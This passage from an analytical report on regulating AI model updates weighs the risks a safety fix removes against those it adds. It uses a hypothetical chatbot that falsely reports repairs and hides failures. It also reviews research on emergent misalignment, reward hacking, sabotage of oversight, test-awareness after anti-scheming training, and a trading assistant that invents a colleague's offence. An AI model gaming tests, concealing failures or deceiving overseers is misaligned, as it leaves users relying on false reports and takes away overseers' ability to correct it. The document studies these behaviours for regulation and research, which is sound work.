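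This would simplify the chatbot's case. If the provider regarded the hidden failures as a dangerous new propensity, it would have to report them at the next date, without anyone first having to decide whether the retraining was a big enough change. It might also reduce the incentive Ball and Ramakrishnan warn about: if dangerous properties trigger a law, developers have a reason not to look for them. The "similarly safe or safer" test creates a similar problem, because it counts only differences the provider knows about.

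Under the proposal, the developer would still have to judge which changes between reports carried a substantial added risk, and it would be unlikely to see that risk in a retraining meant to make the model safer. The regular reports would contain only what the developer had found. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that the approach could miss dangerous models from smaller companies.

The EU's Code already provides for oversight of developers as well as models. Each signatory must have a safety framework that describes how it manages systemic risk. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate, for example because a model's propensities have materially changed. How much this would help with unexpected side effects depends on what companies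 put in their frameworks.

AI companies commit to very little searching for unknown risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The highest overall score was 34% and the median was 18%, and no company received more than 10% for a process to identify new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 indicated that adversarial testing might reveal some, and NVIDIA mentioned possible tests for "emerging risks", but no company described an explicit plan to look for them. The researchers assessed written commitments, so a company may search more widely in practice than it promises. But a regulator can hold a company only to what its framework contains.

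Developers also change their frameworks, often without a clear public explanation. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. Developers published some account of the changes for eight of these revisions, but the accounts did not fully identify 252 of the 392 material changes, or 64%. The share falls to 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment is enough to count. Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers failed to identify 70% of such changes in their accounts, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had sharpened its capability levels, but the new text dropped a numerical example from the threshold for AI that speeds up research.

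The exact percentages warrant some caution. Language models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The coders often disagreed about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part. The 64% figure also excludes five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up text showing every edit. And a company may have good reason to weaken a commitment, for example by dropping a test that no longer works.

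Even the lenient figure is a problem for supervision that relies on these documents. The Code requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework has changed, and California requires a justification within 30 days of a material modification. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both with a general description, and proposes requiring it to list each material change and its direction. The AI Office could compare the versions itself, because signatories must send it each updated framework within five business days. It would then notice if the chatbot's provider had dropped a promise to test retrained models against older versions, provided the earlier framework contained one.

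## The case for judging the total risk

A review of any depth can produce mixed results. Suppose the provider runs the same tests on both versions of the chatbot and finds that retraining made cyberattacks much less likely but hidden failures more common. Someone must then decide whether the new version may stay on the market. Supporters of judging the total risk would compare the harm the fix prevents with the harm it adds, and accept the update if the total risk falls.

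The idea grew out of American debates about health, safety and environmental rules. In the 1985 essay *Redistributing Risk*, Whipple warned that a safety rule can simply move a risk from one technology or group of people to another. Graham and Wiener developed this concern into a method in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. They use "target risk" for the risk that a measure is mainly supposed to reduce, and "countervailing risk" for a risk that results from the measure.

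### Four ways a fix can shift a risk

Graham and Wiener classify countervailing risks by whether the type of harm changes and whether the people affected change. This gives four kinds, which Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), summarise in a critique of the method. Each could follow from a model update:

- In a risk offset, the same people face the same type of harm. After a ban on cyclamates, artificial sweeteners linked to cancer, consumers turned to saccharin, which researchers then linked to cancer too. Similarly, attackers whom the retrained chatbot turns away might get the same help from a rival model and attack the same companies.
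- In a risk substitution, the same people face a different harm. The flame retardant Tris protected children from burning pyjamas but increased their risk of certain cancers. A company that uses the chatbot to maintain its software might suffer fewer cyberattacks but more undetected faults.
- In a risk transfer, different people face the same type of harm. Recycling lead batteries can expose smelter workers and their neighbours to lead. A filter that blocks only requests for help with attacking banks might lead attackers to choose hospitals.
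- In a risk transformation, both the harm and the people change. Stricter fuel economy rules reduce pollution, but they may also lead people to drive smaller cars that protect them less in a crash. The chatbot's retraining might spare a bank from an attack while a patient suffers because the chatbot falsely reported that it had repaired a hospital's software.

These examples don't show that such shifts are typical. Whipple wrote that nobody knew how common they were, and that many safety measures, perhaps most, worked without any obvious shift.

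In *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, Sunstein (1996) proposed making the idea law. Agencies would have to ensure, where feasible, that their rules did not create greater risks than the ones they regulated. The duty would fall on the regulator, not the company. Applied to AI, it would require the AI Office to consider side effects both before asking for a retraining and when judging the result.

American courts have sometimes required this kind of comparison. In a 1999 case about limits on ground-level ozone, industry groups argued that ozone blocks some ultraviolet light, so reducing it could cause more cataracts and skin cancers. The Environmental Protection Agency replied that the law let it consider only ozone's harmful effects. Judge Stephen Williams found it "bizarre" that a health law would make the agency ignore half of a substance's effects on health, and the court told the agency to reconsider.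 According to Rascoff and Revesz, the agency did so and proposed keeping its limits because it judged the lost protection negligible compared with the benefits. Critics said it had given the evidence too little weight. Still, the case shows that a regulator can consider a side effect without abandoning the rule.

### Adding up the harm

The total-risk view is easiest to examine as a sum:

Change in expected harm = Σ (p<sub>new</sub> × s<sub>new</sub> − p<sub>old</sub> × s<sub>old</sub>)

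Here p is the probability of a particular harm within a year, s is its severity, and Σ means adding the results for all the risks. If an update changes only the probabilities, each term is the change in probability times the severity. A negative total means the update reduces expected harm.

The figures below are invented. Severity is in millions of euros, though a real assessment would also have to account for deaths, injuries and violations of rights. The limits are the highest probabilities that the provider considers acceptable.

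| Risk | Severity | Old probability | New probability | Limit | Old expected harm | New expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major cyberattack with the chatbot's help | 1,000 | 10% | 2% | 3% | 100 | 20 |
| Serious accident after a hidden failure | 500 | 4% | 10% | 5% | 20 | 50 |
| Large-scale manipulation | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | | | 130 | 80 |

The retraining reduces expected harm by €50 million a year, so a regulator applying a net-risk rule would accept it. If each risk had to be acceptable on its own, the regulator would reject it, because accidents after hidden failures are now twice as likely as the limit allows.

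Requiring every risk to be acceptable also rules out the old chatbot, whose cyber risk is far over the limit, and does not show which version is worse. The net-risk rule does show this, but it is very permissive, because the probability of an accident could rise to 20%, four times the limit, before the new version's total risk matched the old one's.

One practical advantage of the sum is that the regulator can leave out any risk that the update did not change, because only differences affect the result. In the table, manipulation adds €10 million to both totals, so leaving it out would not change the result. But the provider must test for manipulation, or have another good reason, before saying that the risk stayed the same.

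### Why the Code limits each risk

The Code of Practice has good reason to require that every systemic risk be acceptable, not only the total. A net-risk decision about hidden failures depends on the estimate for cyberattacks, and the provider has an interest in making its fix look effective. If the retraining had really cut the probability of an attack only from 10% to 8%, the new total would be €140 million, higher than before the update. A separate limit on hidden failures does not depend on how well the cyber fix worked.

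The requirement on overall risk rules out models whose individual risks are each acceptable but add up to too much. If all three risks in the table were exactly at their limits, expected harm would be €75 million. A provider willing to accept at most €60 million overall would have to reject the model.

The Code's safety margins leave some room for trade-offs below the limits. Samwald and colleagues want a margin to cover changes in the sources of a risk, weaknesses in the assessment, and the possibility that someone circumvents or disables a mitigation. The limit for accidents after hidden failures is 5%, so if the provider chose a margin of two percentage points, its estimate could be no higher than 3%. An update that raised the probability from 2% to 3% could still pass, provided the overall risk was also acceptable. Better tests might justify a margin of one point, which would allow an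 estimate of 4%. But no margin could justify the 10% in the table, because a margin can only make a limit stricter.

The Code requires a margin to be appropriate for the risk but does not specify how wide it should be. A provider that narrowed a margin just after a fix had raised that risk would need to justify doing so.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The total is least reliable for the most serious risks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that no relevant historical data exist for loss of control over an AI system, and that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Expert estimates are usually too general to help with an update. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 12%, even if governments and companies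 took pragmatic measures. That figure is for AI in general, so it can't be used to tell whether retraining made a particular chatbot more dangerous.

A very severe risk can change the result even if its probability is tiny. Suppose the hidden failures could also contribute to a loss of control that would cost €100 billion. If the retraining raised the probability of that disaster by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000, its net benefit of €50 million would disappear. No existing test could rule out an increase that small.

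Defenders of the net-risk approach can reply that the calculation is still useful because it shows what the AI Office would have to believe to reject the fix. Separate limits on each risk do not remove the uncertainty either. A provider that cannot estimate the probability of losing control also cannot show that the probability is below a limit, so it relies on substitutes such as capability tiers.

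A regulator can also treat extreme harms more strictly than a simple sum of risks would. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a threshold can be a single expected value or several pairs of likelihood and severity. Under a single expected value, a 10% chance of losing €100 million counts the same as a one-in-10,000 chance of losing €100 billion. With several pairs, a regulator could tolerate the first risk and forbid the second.

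Adding up risks one by one can also miss how they interact. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, notes that the joint effect of several hazards may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if a company asks the chatbot to close a security hole and it falsely reports success, the company won't know the hole is still open, which makes a cyberattack easier. A table that lists false reports and cyberattacks in separate rows would then understate the harm.

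A risk that nobody has measured adds nothing to the total, however large it is. The chatbot's hidden failures, for example, would have counted as zero before the unrequested test. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and by Neth, on a model in which pursuing measurable goals drives down whatever nobody can measure. Something similar could happen if approval depended on the measured total, because providers would have a strong incentive to improve the scores that count and little incentive to protect anything else.

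### Harms that fall on different people

Expected harm can fall while some people become worse off. The retraining may make a bank safer but a hospital patient less safe, and that patient has no reason to be satisfied that the average risk fell.

Sunstein wanted agencies to reduce total risk, but he did not think counting expected deaths was enough. People also care whether a risk is voluntary, unfairly distributed or especially dreaded, and whether it could cause a catastrophe or burden future generations. He considered these concerns rational and recommended that officials start with the experts' figures and then take the concerns into account.

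The people exposed to the chatbot's risks differ in how far they accepted them. The victims of a cyberattack never agreed to the risk. A software company that lets the chatbot work unsupervised chose to do so and could check the results, but its own customers may know nothing about it. The AI Office could ask the provider to list who gains and who loses next to each figure, and refuse an update that leaves any group facing too great a risk. This answers much of the fairness objection, but the total would no longer decide alone, because the regulator would again be applying a limit, this time to the risk each group faces.

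### Who uses the method, and for what

Rascoff and Revesz accept that regulators should consider side effects, but object that users of risk trade-off analysis look only for harmful ones. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars, for example, cleaned the air and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analyst who counts the unsafe small cars a rule encourages, but not the lives it happens to save, will underestimate the benefits of regulation.

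They trace the bias to the method's history as a tool of deregulation. In 1992 the White House budget office held up a rule on more than 600 workplace air contaminants, reasoning that compliance costs could lower workers' incomes and so damage their health. The office backed down after protests in Congress, and congressional investigators found that it had applied the method incorrectly. Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book, describes a wider suspicion among environmentalists that risk analysis holds back regulation.

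Graham and Wiener acknowledged that side benefits exist but expected them to be rarer than side harms. They argued that well-organised groups press regulators to shift risks onto people who have no say, while no similar pressure produces accidental benefits. Rascoff and Revesz reply that such pressure could explain at most the risks that move to other people, which are only two of the four kinds. Their reply is convincing, and it applies to AI too. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for cyberattacks might also make it refuse to help with fraud, even if no group pressed for that.

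Looking back 25 years later, Wiener agrees that a full analysis must include side benefits and says that the 1995 book already called for this. The formula above is not biased toward leaving them out, because it counts risks that fall as well as risks that rise. But people decide what goes into it, and a provider will list possible side harms if it does not want to retrain its model, or benefits if it wants to release an update.

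Some claimed benefits would be very hard to check. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) mentions but does not develop the argument that a model could make society so much more resilient that it is safe on balance even if some people misuse it. The chatbot's provider might say that it helps defenders repair more weaknesses than attackers exploit. If that is true, the benefit should count in the total. But the AI Office should expect evidence as good as it would for a claimed side harm, such as repairs that someone has checked and that defenders would not otherwise have made. The chatbot's own reports of repairs would be weak evidence if it hides its failures.

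The search for side effects, good or bad, has to stop somewhere. Sunstein would weigh the harm from delay and the resources needed to investigate against the chance that the answer will change the decision. He admits that this is circular, because a regulator needs some idea of a side effect before it can decide whether to investigate it. For the chatbot, the first steps are still fairly clear. Running existing honesty tests on both versions takes little effort and could change the decision. Tracing the effects through every customer's product would take far longer and is hard to justify unless an early result is worrying.

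### Precaution on both sides

The Code recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a systemic risk. A cautious regulator could find good reasons to object to either version of a model, because nobody fully understands the update's side effects, and rejecting the update can mean keeping a model that is known to help attackers.

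Wiener thinks the case for precaution is strongest for risks that could end civilisation, because nobody could learn from the experience. He adds that precautions against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another, and that regulators must weigh this too.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give an example from AI involving hypothetical future systems that surpass humans in virtually every intellectual ability. Training such a system to do what its users want makes it less likely to seize power for itself, but more useful to a person who wants to seize power with it. They argue that many current training methods plausibly increase this risk of misuse. However, they see the trade-off as one that depends on circumstances and requires evidence, and they show that a method could in principle make a system less likely to seize power without increasing the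 risk of misuse. A regulator that applied precaution only to systems that disobey would miss the risk from people misusing obedient ones.

The AI Office therefore cannot use the principle to choose between the two chatbots. The principle can still be a reason to prefer a reversible choice, such as a temporary restriction.

### Four options instead of two

Besides keeping the old chatbot or replacing it with the new one, the provider could release the new version with restrictions or withdraw the chatbot altogether. Each option affects what people do next, including which other models they use. Whipple's essay cites a similar problem with the pesticide EDB, whose leading alternatives had been studied less and might have been no safer.

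Suppose the restricted version is the retrained chatbot, allowed to do long tasks only if a person checks each stage. This restriction lowers the probability of an accident after a hidden failure from 10% to 3%, and the chatbot's expected harm from €80 million to €45 million. The next table adds invented figures for the extra harm caused when attackers and ordinary users switch to other models.

| Option | Harm from the chatbot (€ million) | Extra harm through other models (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
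|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Release the new version | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Release a restricted new version | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Withdraw the chatbot | 0 | 70 | 70 |

If the AI Office compared only the old and new versions, it would approve the new one and miss two better options. The restricted version has the lowest total risk and also meets each of the provider's limits, so the net-risk rule and the every-risk rule lead to the same choice in this case. The difference in total risk between restriction and withdrawal is too small to rely on, so it would make sense to decide between them partly by what honest users would lose, since the table includes only harm.

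A restriction can have side effects. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that features designed to make people engage with an AI system's recommendations can increase their workload and frustration. Tired users might start approving each stage without reading it, which would make the 3% figure too optimistic.

A fix that reduces both risks, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior move", would be better still. His example is the car airbag, which saved adults but killed some children. The solution was to put children in the back seat and design airbags that adjusted how they inflated. The chatbot's provider could try training the model to admit failure as well as to refuse cyber requests, or add a separate program that checks whether a repair works. The Code encourages targeted methods that reduce a risk while preserving useful abilities, but acknowledges that they take more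 effort. The restricted version could be available in the meantime.

Sometimes no version of a model will meet every limit. A signatory to the Code must then withhold or withdraw the model until one does, even if users would move to something more dangerous, because the Code's test covers only the risks that stem from the provider's own model. The AI Office, however, could reasonably consider what people would use instead when it decides whether a restriction or withdrawal is necessary and appropriate. Every provider can point to a worse competitor, so the Office would need evidence that users would really switch. It could also act against the other model if that model falls under the same rules.

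## Experiments on whether correcting one behaviour disturbs others

To compare the risks a fix removes with those it adds, a regulator needs some idea of how fixes affect the rest of a model. The four views differ on this. If side effects are rare and small, the AI Office loses little by running the cyber test and closing the case, but if they are common, it needs a wider check.

Researchers can test whether correcting one behaviour disturbs others by saving a copy of a model, training the original further and running the same tests on both versions. In a good experiment, they also train another copy for equally long on harmless material, to separate the effect of what the model was trained on from the effect of any further training.

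Some experiments deliberately teach a model something bad and measure how far the effects spread. Others try to make a model safer and measure behaviour that the training did not target. Only the second kind resembles the chatbot's retraining, but much of what researchers know about why the effects of training spread comes from the first kind.

### How far a bad lesson spreads

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a little further training can weaken a model's refusals, even if the training data are harmless. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning that it was insecure. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports such misbehaviour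 in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, suggesting that the apparent intention behind the examples mattered more than the code.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misconduct, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a grader scores them. Training on natural,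 human-written data caused broad misconduct only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Reinforcement learning that led a model to cheat on real coding tasks did not cause broad misconduct, though it increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

How much a model changes depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight openly available models on 13 sets of bad examples and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. They excluded items from the subject of the training and expressed each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

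Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If a model deceived in 50% of the tests before training and 60% afterwards, Δ would be 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. The average Δ across behaviours and training sets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Qwen's average may be near zero because the researchers trained a small add-on that, in 48 of the model's 64 layers, did not alter the part that combines information from different words.

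Deception was the largest change in nine of the 13 training sets, which is a concern because deception can hide failures. But the base models already deceived in roughly half to two-thirds of the tests, so the formula makes a modest absolute increase look large. Each combination had only one training run, and a repeat might have produced a different result.

Domingues and colleagues also trained further copies on good answers to the same questions, and those copies hardly changed. This is reassuring for providers, because a safety fix normally uses good examples. But harmless training data can occasionally have unexpected effects too. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on outdated bird classifications shifted the identity a model adopted.

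### Repairs that reach chat but not agents

In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported on models that had learned "reward hacking", or earning the training score without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass while leaving the program broken. The models' misconduct spread well beyond coding. The researchers applied standard safety training, which uses human judgements of a model's answers. According to the summary in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), the model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

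This is a reason for the chatbot's provider not to test a fix only in conversation when customers use the model for long jobs. It is weaker evidence that fixes create new risks, because the misconduct in agent tasks was a residual risk that existed before the safety training and remained afterwards.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar but much smaller effect in *Conditional misalignment*. They took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misconduct fell almost to zero on the usual questions. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high, while the original GPT-4o stayed at zero. That is only about ten bad answers in 2,400, from 100 answers to each of eight questions in each of three training runs.

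The gap was far wider when the training set contained both good and bad examples. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, and 22.3% with the coding format. Commercial training data are also mixtures, although a provider would not knowingly include such a large share of insecure code.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests advanced models for deception, reported training models not to take covert actions, such as concealing what they had done from the people they worked for. Covert actions fell sharply, but the models also became more aware that they were being tested. The training may have made them more honest, or it may have partly taught them to behave well in situations that look like tests. Either effect would lower the rate of covert actions in tests.

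A precaution can also worsen the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the way to score highly was to cheat. As in Anthropic's study, models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in other settings. In one scenario, a model working as a trading assistant could invent an offence by a human colleague to expand its role.

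Jose and Stastny hoped to prevent this by first training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults. They reasoned that if the model regarded cheating as acceptable, learning to cheat would not teach it to behave badly in general. When questioned, the model endorsed this view of cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, its average misconduct score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. The documents also caused some misconduct before the model had learned to cheat, though only on one test. A regulator that had only asked the model about its views would have concluded that the precaution worked.

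### Defences against one risk, tested on others

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on side effects in *One Risk Down, Another Up*. They studied 32 models whose developers had tried to reduce one of three types of risk: unsafe content and misuse, unfair bias, or loss of privacy. They trained 18 of these themselves, applying six methods to three small models, and took the other 14 from the inventors of various defences. For each model, they measured changes in the two types of risk that the defence did not target. They excluded cases where the original risk was too close to zero for a percentage change to mean much, leaving 166 comparisons.

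In 128 of these, or 77%, the other risk changed by a statistically significant amount. It rose in 83 and fell in 45. The balance depended on the purpose of the defence, as the 18 models trained under matched conditions show:

| Purpose of the defence | Other risks that rose | Other risks that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 17 |
| Fairness | 22 | 8 |
| Privacy | 11 | 12 |

The chatbot's provider could cite the top row in its defence, where safety training reduced other risks about twice as often as it increased them. But that result might not hold for its own model, because the same method sometimes had opposite effects on different models. One safety method increased a privacy risk by 28% in a Llama model with one billion parameters and reduced it by 9% in one with eight billion. Results for the 14 borrowed models were also worse, with 41 increases and only eight decreases.

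Some increases were large. After a privacy defence, the smallest Llama model failed to refuse 50% of harmful instructions, up from 37%. To test whether any training would have had this effect, Meng and colleagues trained the original model for as long on school mathematics problems, and its failure rate fell slightly. They ran the same check on three other increases. The mathematics training reduced the risk in one case and raised it in the other two, but by much less than the defence had.

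Meng and colleagues ran each model five times with different random seeds, so a "significant" difference is one that exceeds the normal variation in a model's answers, not necessarily one that would recur if the model were trained again in the same way. Some of the significant changes are also tiny, including a fall of less than 2% in one fairness score. The 77% figure is therefore evidence that detectable side effects are common in these models, but much weaker evidence of how many of them matter.

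The result also depended on the test. After safety training, one Mistral model answered direct requests for private information as often as before, but leaked 60% more email addresses when the researchers tried to extract them from its memory.

Studies of social bias confirm that correcting one behaviour can improve or worsen others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one kind of bias reduced some others and increased some. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), training against gender and racial bias also improved bias scores for religion, nationality and physical appearance, although only in small, older models.

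### Reasoning lost to refusal training

The chatbot's provider wanted it to refuse dangerous requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy on other tasks a model can lose when it is taught to do this. They trained three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on 1,000 harmful questions. The questions were paired with either blunt refusals after a short, fixed piece of reasoning or longer answers that reasoned about safety. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that drew a harmful answer and the percentage of graduate-level science questions answered correctly.

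| Model and measure | Before | After blunt refusals | After reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, harmful answers | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B, science questions | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek32B, harmful answers | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek32B, science questions | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.6 |
| LIMO32B, harmful answers | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| LIMO32B, science questions | 49.5 | 34.9 | 41.4 |

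Training on blunt refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but undid much of what the models had learned about reasoning. The average score of s1.1-32B on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% its underlying model scored before reasoning training. Training on the longer answers reduced reasoning scores less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. LIMO32B lost eight points on science without becoming any safer.

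This training was unusually harsh because the models saw only harmful questions for five passes through the data, and the blunt refusals taught them to cut their reasoning short. A commercial provider would normally mix in ordinary tasks. Researchers have also found ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote the safety examples to resemble the model's own reasoning, which raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on the same blunt refusals and kept the safety gains. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes selecting moderately difficult examples and rewarding answers that a program can check.

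The idea of an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by alignment training, is older than reasoning models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first thorough study, which found that training on human feedback could harm translation and reading comprehension. Merging models by combining their parameters worked best of the remedies they tried, but a small loss remained.

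Weaker reasoning does not by itself make a model a systemic risk, and it may even make the model less useful to an attacker. But if refusal training makes the chatbot fail more programming jobs, it will also conceal more failures, even if it is no more likely to conceal each one. Suppose it used to fail 10% of long jobs and conceal half of those failures. If it now fails 20% and still conceals half, users receive twice as many false reports.

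### Forgetting a dangerous subject

Instead of training the chatbot to refuse, the provider could try to remove information about how to attack computers from the model. Researchers call this unlearning. It could be a more thorough fix, because a model cannot output information it no longer contains, but defenders need some of the same information.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, mapped this overlap for biological weapons. Starting from 584 topics, they used Wikipedia to find related subjects at increasing distances and wrote about 353,000 multiple-choice questions. They then compared Llama3-8B with versions of it produced by eight unlearning methods. Every method reduced accuracy most on subjects close to the target, and for most methods the effect faded with distance. Two methods caused steep losses even on remote subjects. The pattern for each method was almost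 the same in three other families of models, so a provider may be able to learn something about a method's side effects from tests on other models. Meng and colleagues' results give less reason to expect this for safety training.

Earlier evaluations of the same methods used a general knowledge test and reported very little damage. Rinberg and colleagues also found that the models did much better on new questions about the forbidden topics than on the original test questions. The unlearning had therefore harmed knowledge of neighbouring subjects while leaving some of the dangerous knowledge in place.

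Making a model forget some information can damage its knowledge of subjects with no obvious connection to it. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made a Llama model forget small sets of Wikipedia passages on ordinary topics. Its accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on questions about those passages, 3.6 points on other passages about the same subject, and 2.9 points on unrelated subjects, almost a third of the intended loss. The method was crude and did nothing to protect other knowledge. Two gentler methods did far less damage, but the model also forgot less of what it was meant to forget.

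Su and colleagues could partly predict the damage before any unlearning took place. For one combination of language model and unlearning method, a statistical model that compared the passages to be forgotten with those to be kept explained about 70% of the variation in damage on a subject it had not seen. This supports scaling reassessment to the change, because a provider could concentrate its tests where it expects losses. But the predictions concern knowledge of particular subjects, and a tendency such as hiding failures does not obviously belong to any subject.

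The difficulty is greatest where harmful and useful knowledge are closely related. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard methods can remove isolated facts, such as biographies of invented authors, fairly cleanly, but make a model worse at related harmless tasks when they target knowledge that can be used for both good and harm. In cybersecurity, for example, a chatbot that forgot how attackers exploit a flaw might also become worse at repairing it.

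### Why one lesson affects other behaviour

The best-supported explanation is that a model uses the same internal signals for several kinds of behaviour. Wang and colleagues separated these signals into features and found one they associated with a "toxic persona". It was active in every broadly misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misconduct and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed misconduct, so the feature contributes to the behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the signals a test question produced before the bad training predicted how well aligned the model's answer would be afterwards.

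Researchers still disagree about why training changes these shared signals. One account is that the model infers from the examples what kind of author would write them, and then acts like that author everywhere. Another is that the adjustments that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. If the first account is right, the side effects of a fix depend on the kind of author its examples suggest. Thousands of refusals might suggest a careful author, in which case the chatbot's caution could spread usefully to its reports. They might instead suggest an author anxious to avoid blame, who might conceal a failed repair. If the second account is right, the provider can learn little about side effects from the apparent character of the examples.

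There is also evidence of shared signals in safety defences, but it is weaker. In seven selected cases, Meng and colleagues looked for individual units inside a model that pushed the target risk and another risk in opposite directions. Where the other risk had risen, they returned these units to their earlier levels of activity, which reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase. Doing the same with randomly chosen units had less effect. However, they measured risk only by the probability of a telltale word, such as "Sure" at the start of a reply to a harmful request, and most of the increase often remained unexplained.

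Another explanation is that training rewards a model for looking safe. A grader that does not check the work may score a confident report of success higher than an honest admission of failure. Experiments clearly support part of this explanation. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught models to break rules when doing so earned more reward, even if only a minority of training tasks contained that conflict. It is less clear that safety training teaches models to look safe without being safe. The Anthropic result fits that idea, but it also fits the simpler explanation that lessons about conversation did not carry over to agent tasks. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* also found that safe behaviour, once learned, spread to new tasks and wording, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably produce a superficial fix.

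Forgetting is the simplest explanation, since training on new material can overwrite what a model learned before. It explains lost reasoning well, because the loss grew as the safety examples departed further from the model's usual output, but it explains misconduct less well. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), the scores of all the retrained models fell by similar amounts on several safety tests, even when the training data was harmless, but the models differed clearly in how badly they behaved as agents. Something specific to the data each model was trained on must have caused that difference.

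### Remedies that avoided the side effect

Misconduct that a model learned from harmful data is sometimes easy to reverse with further training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training on only 200 harmless examples removed the misconduct from a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues' results with a coding format show why a provider should also test the repaired model in settings that resemble the training that caused the misconduct.

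Another approach is to include training examples of the behaviour that should stay the same. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained to stop refusing requests on one subject also refused less on others. Adding training examples from the affected subjects largely restored those refusals. The experiment weakened a safeguard, but the technique should also suit a safety fix. The chatbot's provider could add examples of honest reports about failed repairs to its refusal training.

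Meng and colleagues identified the units that linked the two risks, then repeated the defence while keeping the associated parameters fixed. In the Llama model, the rate of failure to refuse harmful instructions had originally risen from 37% to 50%. This time it rose only to 42%, and the privacy defence still met its target. In five selected cases, the method offset between 35% and 196% of the unwanted increase in the other risk. A figure above 100% means that the other risk ended up lower than before the defence.

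Both techniques require the provider to know which side effect it wants to prevent, so they are of little use until the unrequested test has revealed the hidden failures.

"Inoculation prompting" needs less precise knowledge. During training, developers tell the model that a bad behaviour is acceptable in this setting, so that learning it does not lead to wider misconduct. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models that received this instruction still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that never learned to cheat. They note that another team found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that a similar or even opposite instruction can later trigger the misconduct again.

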